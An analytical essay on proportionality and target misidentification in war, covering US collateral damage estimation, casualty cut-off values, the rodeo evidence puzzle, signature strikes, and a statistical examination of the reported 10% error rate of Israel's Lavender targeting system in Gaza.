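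In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the victim was to be innocent, given the killer's evidence. On this view, a commander who kills a wrongly listed civilian after seeing a 40% chance of error does something worse than one who does so after seeing a 10% chance.

The expected-harm formula doesn't treat a mistaken killing as worse when the chance of error was higher. Raising that chance from 10% to 40% multiplies the target's share of the expected harm by four. If a mistaken killing at 40% were also twice as bad as one at 10%, that share would be eight times as great. The formula also leaves out Haque's asymmetry, because it gives a civilian killed by the attacker the same weight as one the attack might save. Anyone persuaded by Haque or Lazar should therefore regard the formula as too permissive.

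The value of the target matters on both views. If a fighter is about to kill many people, holding fire also risks innocent lives, and a rule against every attack with a chance of error would require soldiers to accept those deaths. This argument for attacking is much weaker for the junior member asleep at home, because killing him is far less certain to save anyone.

### How American forces estimate harm to civilians

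American forces estimate harm to bystanders with a standard procedure, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). It rests on five questions:

1. Has the force positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
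4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts answer the middle questions in up to five levels. At level 1, they draw a hazard area around the target large enough for almost any conventional American weapon. If the area contains nothing civilian, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise, they repeat the assessment at levels 2 to 4 for particular types of weapon, fuzes and angles of attack. For example, a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target building scatters fewer fragments, so the hazard area shrinks.

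At level 5, the analysts estimate casualties if civilians are still at risk. According to the Joint Staff briefing, they multiply the affected area by the population density and a casualty factor, using different densities for day and night. Suppose a strike affects 400 square metres of housing with five people per 100 square metres at night, and the casualty factor is 0.25. There are 20 people in the area, so the estimate is 20 × 0.25, or five casualties. The count includes injuries, so it isn't quite the same as b.

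This estimate does not include the chance of misidentification. Positive identification, or "reasonable certainty" about the target, is a yes-or-no condition at the start. Analysts stop if it is not met and otherwise continue as if the target were certainly lawful. Under the 2015 instruction, others establish positive identification, and the analyst only confirms that they have done so. A man alone in a field gets the same "low" rating whether the force is 75% or 99% sure that he is a lawful target, as long as it regards both as reasonable certainty.

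The method quantifies other uncertainties. Analysts allow for error in the weapon's aim and in the target's coordinates, each expressed as the radius of a circle that contains the true point 90% of the time. They combine the two by adding the squares and taking the square root, so errors of 3 and 4 metres give a total of 5 metres. This total measures how far the bomb may land from the intended point, and does not include the chance that the person there has been misidentified.

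The estimate leaves out misidentification even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff write in a footnote to the same instruction that reports from operations indicate "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The footnote gives no figures, and a majority of incidents may not mean a majority of deaths, since one strike on a crowded building can kill more people than many mistaken strikes on individuals.

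The footnote also uses "collateral damage" more broadly than the 2009 definition, which covered only people who were not the intended target. Neither usage settles the legal dispute. The 2015 instruction states that it does not affect commanders' legal obligations and warns against treating the method as state practice in customary law.

American forces have since adopted a newer edition, which is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats misidentification differently. Published research on automating the assessment has a similar structure. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a model trained to classify attacks as proportional or disproportional. Its sample rule combines injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage, with no term for the chance that the target is the wrong person. The model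 classified 72% of cases correctly when the researchers left out psychological harm and 64% when they included it.

### Casualty cut-off values

Under the 2015 instruction, commanders compared the casualty estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the rules of engagement set for a particular operation. An estimate above that value made the target "CDE 5-High" and sent the decision up the chain of command. According to the 2009 briefing, such targets normally needed approval from the president or the secretary of defence.

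Defense Daily traces these values to a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, an air force officer involved in the operation, recalled that a drone crew had identified Omar with certainty but that four people were with him. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. A military lawyer considered them civilians because nobody could prove otherwise, so the commander had to hold fire. The American command for the region later set numerical limits so that commanders could settle such arguments in advance.

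The Omar case also shows that misidentification can affect b. If each of the four people had an 80% chance of being a bodyguard and therefore a lawful target, the expected number of civilian deaths was 0.8. If the doubt rule required the commander to presume that all four were civilians, the expected number was four. Supporters of the expected-harm view need to decide whether to weight bystanders by the probability that they are civilians. Doing so would make some attacks easier to justify.

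The limit was 30 civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003. Later limits depended on the target, but could be raised on request. Gersten said the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. He described telephoning General Lloyd Austin to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin approved such requests every time. An attack with an estimate below the limit was not automatically proportionate, because commanders still had to compare the expected harm with the advantage of that attack.

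A planner couldn't simply add 1 − q to these estimates. With a cut-off of zero, even a strike on a target identified with 99% certainty would exceed it, because the expected number of civilian deaths would be 0.01. Every strike would therefore need higher approval. The force would have to set a separate limit for misidentification or choose a small number to replace zero.

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against the Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians.

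The casualty estimates were also unreliable. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Iraq war in 2003, recalled using old census figures. He said the military didn't compare predicted deaths with actual ones, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool works. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm.

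A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how large those differences can be. American forces bombed a building to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died after the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The estimation method doesn't cover secondary explosions, although commanders using it are told to remain aware of them.

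For crowded targets, an error in b, the expected number of bystander deaths, can easily exceed the expected harm from misidentifying the target. If b is really 18 rather than 15, the planner has missed three expected deaths, 30 times the 0.1 added by a 10% chance of misidentification. Better population data would probably improve the forecast in such cases more than a better classifier would. For a man alone on a road, the chance of misidentification is likely to be the largest part of the expected harm.

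### How far experts disagree

Even with accurate figures for q and b, the commander still has to decide how many civilian deaths the advantage is worth. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how consistently people make that judgment by giving participants two wartime scenarios and asking how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens.

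The researchers examined whether members of each expert group agreed with one another, responded to the relevant facts, and were biased by irrelevant influences. Unlike the lay participants, the academics and officers responded appropriately to the relevant facts. They also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how much harm was acceptable. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

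Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing element as a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. The researchers had hoped experts would provide it, but "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". Knowing a classifier's error rate doesn't determine the coefficient either.

It can still make each person's judgment more consistent. Suppose an officer would accept up to c bystander deaths to kill a particular target whose identity is certain. If the officer applies the same standard to expected harm and advantage, the attack is acceptable only if b + (1 − q) is no more than q × c. The limit on bystander deaths is then:

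b ≤ q × (c + 1) − 1

| Limit if the target is certain | Limit at q = 90% | Limit at q = 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 13.4 | 8.6 |

The three officers still disagree widely, but each has to lower the limit as the identification becomes less certain. An officer who would accept no bystander deaths couldn't attack anyone whose identity was in doubt. The experiment gives some reason to think officers could make such adjustments, because the officers in it responded well to relevant facts. It also suggests that a precise figure for q could make the whole judgment seem more precise than it is, since most of the disagreement is about c.

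Better information about targets probably wouldn't remove that disagreement. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes experiments in which people on the left and right differed over how many civilian deaths were acceptable. One of the experiments took place during the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023. When researchers told participants that their political group's view differed from what they had assumed, the participants changed their beliefs about the group but not their own judgments.

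*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the 2020 experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which concerns the decision-maker's character. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead focus on how a force prepares its decision and investigates civilian harm afterwards. Under Cohen's approach, a planner could record q and b before each strike, and investigators could later compare them with who died.

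## The view that error rates cannot justify attacking an individual

Planners who record q, the probability that a target is lawful, often take it from the share of correct names on a classifier's list. Some critics argue that a commander who knows that 90% of the names are correct knows how well the classifier works, but still has no ground for attacking any individual on the list. The arguments for this view concern what makes a person a lawful target, how figures affect the people who use them, and how evidence about a group differs from evidence about one of its members. Few of the writers who make these arguments would accept the whole view.

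### Resemblance and status

Civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause harm of a certain seriousness, such as damage to the enemy's military operations, and it must cause that harm directly. It must also have a "belligerent nexus", meaning the person acts in support of one side and against the other.

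Andersin argues that nobody can apply these conditions by calculation, because they depend on the circumstances and on what the person intended. A classifier finds people whose records resemble those of known fighters, but it cannot detect the reason for the resemblance. More phone records would probably not have helped SKYNET distinguish the journalist it ranked highly from a real courier.

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives examples of how slight a resemblance could lead a system to propose a target. It might flag someone who went to the same school as an enemy fighter or shares an acquaintance with one. If fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, it might start proposing all school buses and ambulances as targets.

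This argument is strongest for civilians who fight occasionally, because their status depends on what they are doing at the time. It is weaker for members of armed groups. A man's frequent calls to a group's commanders are some evidence that he is a member, and the American reading requires only membership. The calls are weaker evidence that he has the fighting role the ICRC requires, because the group's bookkeeper may call the same commanders.

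### What a face match can establish

Facial recognition can identify someone without establishing whether the law allows an attack on him. The software converts measurements of a face into a numerical template, compares it with templates in a database, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, report success rates above 99% with purpose-made photographs, but error rates of 20% or more with poor ones.

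The threshold also affects the error rate. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's software on 533 members of Congress, the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police photographs of people who had been arrested. The test used a threshold of 80%, while Amazon recommended 95% for police work.

Even when software matches a face to the right file, the person may not be a lawful target. Suppose 80% of the people whom a force has on file as fighters are lawful targets on the day of the attack. If 95% of matches are right, and nobody whom the software wrongly matches is a lawful target, 76% of the attacks will reach a lawful target. Raising the accuracy of the matches to 99% increases this to 79%. Better cameras cannot raise it above 80%, because they do not correct errors in the files.

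Rosenzweig and Pacholska defend the military use of facial recognition but accept this limit. They consider identity irrelevant when a civilian fights only sporadically. In their view, a match helps when the force already knows that someone belongs to an armed group and has other intelligence that he is a threat. They warn that forces may then attack former fighters who no longer pose a threat, which would amount to unlawful punishment.

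An attack can also be lawful despite a mistake about identity. If a drone crew mistakes one fighter for another, the man they kill may also have been a lawful target.

### When figures replace judgment

Commanders may misuse a probability even when it is good evidence. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems risk reducing proportionality to a computation. She sees them as continuing a trend that includes the casualty cut-off values American forces once used. Officers may start to treat any estimate below a cut-off as permission to attack. In Dorsey's view, the proportionality judgment is meant to be difficult because so much depends on it.

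One danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose software predicts that a strike on a building would kill four civilians. New reports then show that several families have moved in, and a fresh estimate would be about 20. A commander who started from four might raise the estimate only to eight. Dorsey also warns that commanders who regularly follow recommendations may gradually lose the ability to make these judgments themselves.

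In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin applies the point to individual recommendations. If a system attaches a misleadingly high confidence score to a name, a commander may become less willing to question the recommendation.

Software can also change how armed forces understand the law. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains that developers need precise values where the treaties use open terms. A force might define "doubt" as anything below 80% certainty. It might consider a precaution infeasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below 20% and the military drawbacks are serious. It might define direct participation in hostilities by profiles of behaviour. Vestner expects officers to eventually apply such definitions even when working without software.

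A profile of observable behaviour can leave out part of the legal test. Suppose a man shoots at soldiers who are looting his house and threatening his family. Under the ICRC's guidance he is not taking part in hostilities, because he is defending his family rather than supporting the enemy, but a camera would record only a man firing at soldiers. Vestner recognises that the belligerent nexus is hard to identify because it depends so much on perceived intent.

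Numerical definitions also move decisions away from the commander. Legal advisers who set the limit for doubt at 80% before a war make one judgment for thousands of later attacks. An officer who sees only that a name is above the limit may not know what the advisers assumed.

Vestner describes this trend without opposing it. If allies agreed on shared values, the law could become more definite, and he doesn't think targeting would necessarily become less humane. A published figure for doubt would also be easier to criticise than an officer's unstated sense of it.

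Dorsey's argument is mainly about how people behave when they receive a number. It supports better training, or asking commanders for their own estimate before they see the software's. It doesn't show that the number is irrelevant, and refusing to look at an error rate won't improve a commander's judgment. Dorsey recommends training and safeguards for human judgment and does not call for a ban.

### The crowd without tickets

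A well-known puzzle about courts comes closer to the commander's problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a version of it in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 100 paid and the other 900 climbed over the fence. The organiser has no record of who paid and sues a randomly chosen spectator for the price of a ticket. A civil claim usually has to be only more likely true than not, and this one has a 90% chance of being true.

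Most people still think the organiser should lose. Yet they would accept a guard's testimony that this man climbed the fence, even if such testimony were right only 80% of the time.

Philosophers disagree about why. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against someone should have a suitable causal connection to what he did. The man's climbing would explain the guard's report, but the proportion of other people who climbed has no such connection to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher instead point to what would have happened if he had paid. The guard would probably not have reported him, but the organiser's statistics would have been almost the same.

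Enoch and his colleagues also argue from incentives. If courts accepted the statistics, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from losing a lawsuit, so people would have less reason to buy one. The law of armed conflict gives civilians a similar reason to stay out of the fighting, because they keep their protection if they do. But staying out does little to protect a man whom a force attacks because of his neighbours or relatives.

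A commander who attacks someone only because 90% of the names on a list are right seems to make the organiser's mistake, though the comparison is imperfect. The organiser chose a spectator at random, whereas the classifier used each person's own records to select 100 people out of 2,000. It listed only ten of the 1,850 people who were not lawful targets. In that respect, the listing resembles the guard's report.

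The table compares three invented cases. In the third, the classifier has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%.

| Evidence against the man | Chance that he is a lawful target | Chance that the same evidence would exist if he were not |
|---|---:|---:|
| He lives in a village where 90% of the men are fighters | 90% | 100% |
| The classifier behind the commander's list flagged him | 90% | 0.5% |
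| He lives in the same village and a weak classifier flagged him | 95% | 30% |

Only the man in the first row is in the same position as the spectator. The man in the third row is the most likely of the three to be a fighter, but the evidence about him personally is much weaker than the evidence about the man in the second row. Anyone persuaded by the puzzle should therefore ask for the classifier's false-positive rate as well as the share of names that are wrong.

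This argument complicates one of the best ways to improve a list, which is to search only a district where many fighters live. The only evidence this adds against each person is his address, which, on this argument, should not help justify killing him. The restriction is still worthwhile because it can keep thousands of people off the list.

A low false-positive rate may not be enough to justify an attack either, because it also matters why a person's records look suspicious. One man's phone may often be near rocket launches because he fires the rockets, so his records would change if he stopped. Another man may keep changing phones because the war has displaced him, and his records would look the same whether or not he fought. A classifier could give both men a score of 90. The argument therefore counts most against classifiers that rely on traits with common innocent causes.

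An attack also differs from a lawsuit because it makes no finding that someone did wrong. And a commander who holds fire may allow a fighter to kill people, while the organiser loses only the price of a ticket. These differences explain why soldiers may sometimes have to act on evidence that a court would reject, but not why facts about a man's neighbours should count as evidence against him.

### Informants, uniforms and hidden errors

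Intelligence from informants is probabilistic too, and intelligence services judge informants partly by how often they have been right. If an informant with a 90% record names a man as a fighter, it is hard to see why that record should count toward justifying an attack when a classifier's 90% record does not.

One answer is that analysts can ask the informant what he saw and whether he has a grudge against the man. Andersin notes that users of decision-support systems often can't find out why the software recommended someone. But this objection applies to opaque software rather than to probabilities. Developers could show analysts the records that contributed most to a score, and some informants also refuse to explain how they know what they report.

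Uniforms pose another difficulty because, as Wolf points out, they are proxies too. But soldiers wear them partly to distinguish themselves from civilians, as the law generally requires of combatants, whereas people don't change phones to show that they are fighters. A civilian can also avoid wearing an enemy uniform much more easily than he can avoid having a cousin in an armed group.

A force that refuses to use numbers may also overlook a worse error rate. Suppose analysts working by hand produce a list of 100 names, of which 25 are wrong, but nobody has measured this. If the force rejects a classifier's list of the same length because 10% of the names are wrong, and attacks the people on the analysts' list instead, it attacks 15 more people who are not lawful targets than it would have using the classifier's list. Rosenzweig and Pacholska add that fatigue makes soldiers more likely to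 err but does not affect software. They would see no logical reason to prefer human confirmation if facial recognition became more accurate than people even in field conditions.

Speed can reverse this comparison. If the classifier produces 1,000 names in the time analysts take to produce 100, its list contains 100 wrong names and theirs contains 25. Viveros Álvarez warns that even a low margin of error puts thousands of civilians at risk when software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate.

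The reply about hidden errors succeeds against anyone who refuses to measure error rates. But a force can use them to choose between methods, or to reject a bad one, and still require evidence about the individual before each attack.

### Signature strikes

Lawyers faced a similar problem before today's targeting software. In a signature strike, the attacker believes that the targets' behaviour or other characteristics mark them as militants but does not know who they are. In a personality strike, the attacker knows the target's identity, as the United States did when it killed the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011.

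The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *‘One Hell of a Killing Machine’*, examined the legality of American signature strikes, which made up the great majority of US drone attacks. His announcement of the article on Opinio Juris, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior figures.

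Heller concluded that, depending on the signature, some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it or require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before the attack. People transporting weapons for an armed group may be lawful targets because of what they are doing, even if nobody knows their names. But a man of military age does not become a lawful target just by being in an area where militants operate. In a lecture reported by UCLA, Heller treated "facilitating" as a less certain category, whose legality depends on how one interprets the law.

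Heller's analysis counts against any claim that an attacker must always know who a person is. It also supports distinguishing evidence of conduct from mere resemblance. If the only reason for attacking a man is that his calls and movements fit a profile, the evidence is the same kind as in a signature strike. The attack may look like a personality strike because the classifier's list names him, but his name helps the force find him without strengthening the case against him.

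### What the view would permit

The view still allows several uses of a classifier. For example, a force could use one to decide whom to investigate, but would then need evidence of each person's actions or role before attacking. To test whether that evidence is sufficient, the force could have an officer review the case without seeing the classifier's score. If the officer would not approve the attack, the force would be relying on the score to justify it.

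Facial recognition could confirm that the man in a drone's video is a particular commander whose status the force has already established. Error rates would still help planners choose a classifier and decide how many analysts they need. A low score could also be a reason to call off an attack, since evidence too weak to justify killing someone may still be strong enough to create doubt.

Andersin proposes restrictions that fit this approach. Armed forces may need to limit the systems to certain tasks, restrict their use where many civilians are present, and slow down their decisions. Humans would have to assess each person's legal status.

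The strictest version of the view is hard to defend. It would prohibit an attack based on a classifier that was right 99% of the time, but could permit one based on a witness who was right 80% of the time. In 100 attacks of each kind, the force would attack one person who was not a lawful target if it relied on the classifier, and 20 if it relied on witnesses. A rule about the kind of evidence must therefore also require that the evidence be reliable.

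Even with that addition, the rule has a military drawback. Suppose analysts investigate the commander's 100 names and find good independent evidence against 40 people, of whom 39 are lawful targets. Of the other 60, 51 are lawful targets and nine are not. The commander could not attack any of these 60 on the basis of the list alone, although 85% of them are lawful targets. The rule would spare the nine, but the 51 could go on fighting until the force found evidence against them.

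## Whether an error rate can be known in war: the evidence from Lavender

A commander who never attacks on the basis of a list alone needs only a rough idea of how often the list is wrong. The other three views require a more reliable figure, because it helps determine whether the commander is certain enough, whether another check is worthwhile, or how many civilian deaths to expect. The best-known figure of this kind is the 10% error rate reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. That figure is hard to interpret, and the Israeli military denies much of what its own officers told journalists about the system.

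### What the officers described

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously, for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the officers' accounts.

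According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Four of the officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

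In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after analysts had investigated each one. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, far more people than analysts could investigate by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was 90% accurate, and the army approved its general use. B., a senior officer, said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, before the expected civilian deaths were estimated.

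### The Israeli military's reply

In its response to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. The IDF (2024) gave a longer account in a public statement, last updated on 19 October 2026. Under its rules, a person's inclusion in the database can't be the only basis for an attack. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. In the statement, the IDF describes the data as verified but gives no error rate.

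Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. In footage and slides obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team set the threshold and people made the final decisions. The army first used the system in May 2021. He may have been describing a program other than Lavender.

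Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, so the main dispute is over what Lavender contributed to each decision and what people did with its output. If analysts properly investigated everyone, as the IDF says, 10% could still be the share of wrong entries in the database, but it would not be the share of wrong attacks.

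### What the 10% measures

Some sources have stated the figure imprecisely. For example, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, refers to a "10% identification error margin", which could mean almost any of the measures in the table of errors.

The 10% error rate can't be a false-positive rate. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of the people who were not fighters, it would have listed nearly 230,000 of them, about six times as many names as the whole list contained. The 90% figure also can't be the share of all residents whom Lavender classified correctly. That would mean 230,000 mistakes, so even if all 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender would also have had to miss 193,000 fighters, but the Guardian gives pre-war American and Israeli estimates of only 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing.

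That leaves the false discovery rate, which also fits the officers' description of the check, because the analysts sampled names that Lavender had already selected. On a list of 37,000 names, a 10% rate means 3,700 are wrong and 33,300 are right. Dividing the 3,700 by the roughly 2.26 million residents who were not fighters gives a false-positive rate of about 0.16%.

The officers said they rejected women, so the risk was much higher for men. If a quarter of the population were adult men and nearly all the wrong names were theirs, about 0.7% of the men who were not fighters, or one in 140, would have been on the list.

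The 33,300 supposedly correct names also outnumber the pre-war estimates of Hamas's fighters. If Hamas had 30,000 fighters and Lavender found every one, they would make up 81% of the list. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the rest of the supposedly correct names. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database exists. Sources said the names came from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify.

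If there were 47,653 fighters in total, 33,300 correct names would mean a recall of about 70%. Lavender would have been about 425 times as likely to flag a fighter as to flag anyone else. That is far above the ratios of 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimated for American court tools, but much of the difference comes from leaving out women and children. Among adult men alone, the ratio would be about 100. The reported accuracy is therefore possible, but the total number of fighters is too uncertain to confirm it.

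### How much a sample of several hundred can establish

+972 Magazine gives no exact sample size. If the analysts drew n names at random and found a share p of them wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In about 95 of 100 such samples, the true rate lies within this distance of the measured rate. The table applies the formula to a measured rate of 10%.

| Names checked | Wrong names found | Likely range of the true rate | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
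|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 20 | 5.8–14.2% | 2,200–5,200 |
| 300 | 30 | 6.6–13.4% | 2,400–5,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 7.4–12.6% | 2,700–4,700 |
| 900 | 90 | 8.0–12.0% | 3,000–4,400 |

With 300 names, the range is roughly 7% to 13%. The difference is about 2,500 people and matters a great deal to them, but few of the legal judgments discussed so far would change if the rate were 13% rather than 7%.

The formula assumes that the analysts checked one version of the system once. According to The Guardian, the unit that developed Lavender refined the algorithm and changed its search parameters during the first weeks of the war. If the unit kept checking new versions until one reached 90%, it would have been more likely to approve a version that reached 90% only by chance. If each version's true precision was 87%, a single sample of 300 would show 90% or better about 7% of the time, but at least one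 of five separate samples would do so about 30% of the time. The number of versions the unit tested isn't known. Checking the approved version on a fresh sample would have removed this problem.

### Who decided which names were right

A larger sample would not help if the analysts applied the wrong test. +972 Magazine reports in one passage that Lavender was 90% accurate at identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. Affiliation alone would not meet even the IDF's own legal standard, which requires membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or direct participation in hostilities.

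Suppose that of 300 sampled names, 30 had no connection to Hamas, 30 were civilian employees of its government, 30 belonged to the military wing but had no fighting role, and 210 were fighters. The error rate is 10 percent if only people with no connection to Hamas count as errors, 20 percent if the civilian employees count too, and 30 percent if everyone who was not a fighter counts.

| Test for a correct name | Wrong names in the sample | False discovery rate | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
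|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any affiliation with Hamas | 30 | 10% | 3,700 |
| Membership of the military wing | 60 | 20% | 7,400 |
| Continuous combat function (the ICRC's test) | 90 | 30% | 11,100 |

These numbers are invented, but the officers' accounts give reason to worry about the second row. One officer, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition of "Hamas operative", they would have marked some of these mistakes as correct. Another officer asked whether people who help Hamas without a salary, or people who have left it, count as operatives.

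The analysts may also have lacked the evidence to recognise wrong names. B. explained that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives, which was why the army wanted Lavender. So the analysts probably knew least about junior operatives, who made up most of the list. If they relied on the phone data that Lavender had used, they could have mistaken a man who had been given a fighter's old phone for a fighter as easily as the program did. If they recognised only half the wrong names, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 20%.

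Analysts could also have overstated the error rate. An analyst who found no file on a real fighter might have marked him as an error. If ten of 30 supposed errors were fighters, the true rate would be under 7%.

Developers could not easily have calculated Lavender's error rate from its training data. Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international law researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026 and discussed it in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The program learns from data on a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status nobody has established, so the data include no confirmed civilians on whom to measure false positives.

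With such data, developers can hold back some known militants to estimate recall, and they know how long the list is. They still need the number of fighters to work out the precision:

precision = recall × number of fighters ÷ number of names on the list

With a recall of 80% and a list of 37,000 names, precision is 65% if there are 30,000 fighters and 86% if there are 40,000. The result also depends on whether confirmed militants behave like unidentified ones. Checking a sample of listed names avoids the need to guess the number of fighters, but it works only if the checkers can tell who is a fighter.

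### When the list changes

An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. B. told +972 Magazine that the army lowered its threshold for attack on days when it ran out of people with high enough scores. The number of people listed kept changing, peaking at 37,000. At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and B. said the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

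Suppose the analysts took their sample from a list of 20,000 names, of which 10% were wrong. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, of which 40% are wrong. The longer list contains 8,800 wrong names, or 24%, but the only measured rate is still 10%. These figures are invented, and the length of the list when the analysts checked it is unknown. But the figure of 3,700 wrong names assumes that the names added later were as reliable as those in the sample, which the officers' own accounts make doubtful.

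If the army broadens its definition of an operative to include police officers, a new check using that definition may again find 90% accuracy even though the share of lawful targets among the people marked has fallen. Each measured rate therefore needs a record of the threshold and definition in force at the time.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI tools in the war more for speed than for accuracy. The demand for targets that B. described would push a force to lower the threshold just when it has the least time to measure how that affects the list.

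### From wrong names to deaths

The 3,700 wrong names are not a count of people killed by mistake, and the officers disagree about how many people the army attacked because of the list. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for at most the first two weeks, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's general use about two weeks in, and another officer said the army added everyone on the list to its tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, many of the attacks on junior militants came before the check that produced the 10% figure.

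The figure also leaves out mistakes that arose after the analysts checked the names. A sample taken in October could not capture errors from phones that changed hands in November, and officers told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza constantly changed phones during the war. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home.

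Other strikes hit a house when the target was not there. Abraham and Szor (2026), writing in *‘NAZA’* about their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, say this happened in many cases. Such failures further lower the share of strikes that reach a lawful target, but neither the officers nor the IDF has given a figure for them.

Those strikes also killed families and neighbours. Two officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when it had previously allowed none. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five and later rose again. The officers said the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander, and one said it approved about 300 for an attack on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

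*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports further testimony from the film *NAZA*, named after an Israeli military term for expected civilian casualties. Abraham told Reuters that the expected number could sometimes be 500. The IDF did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the film. *NAZA* partly overlaps with the earlier evidence, since Abraham also conducted the 2024 interviews and had already published some of the film's testimony.

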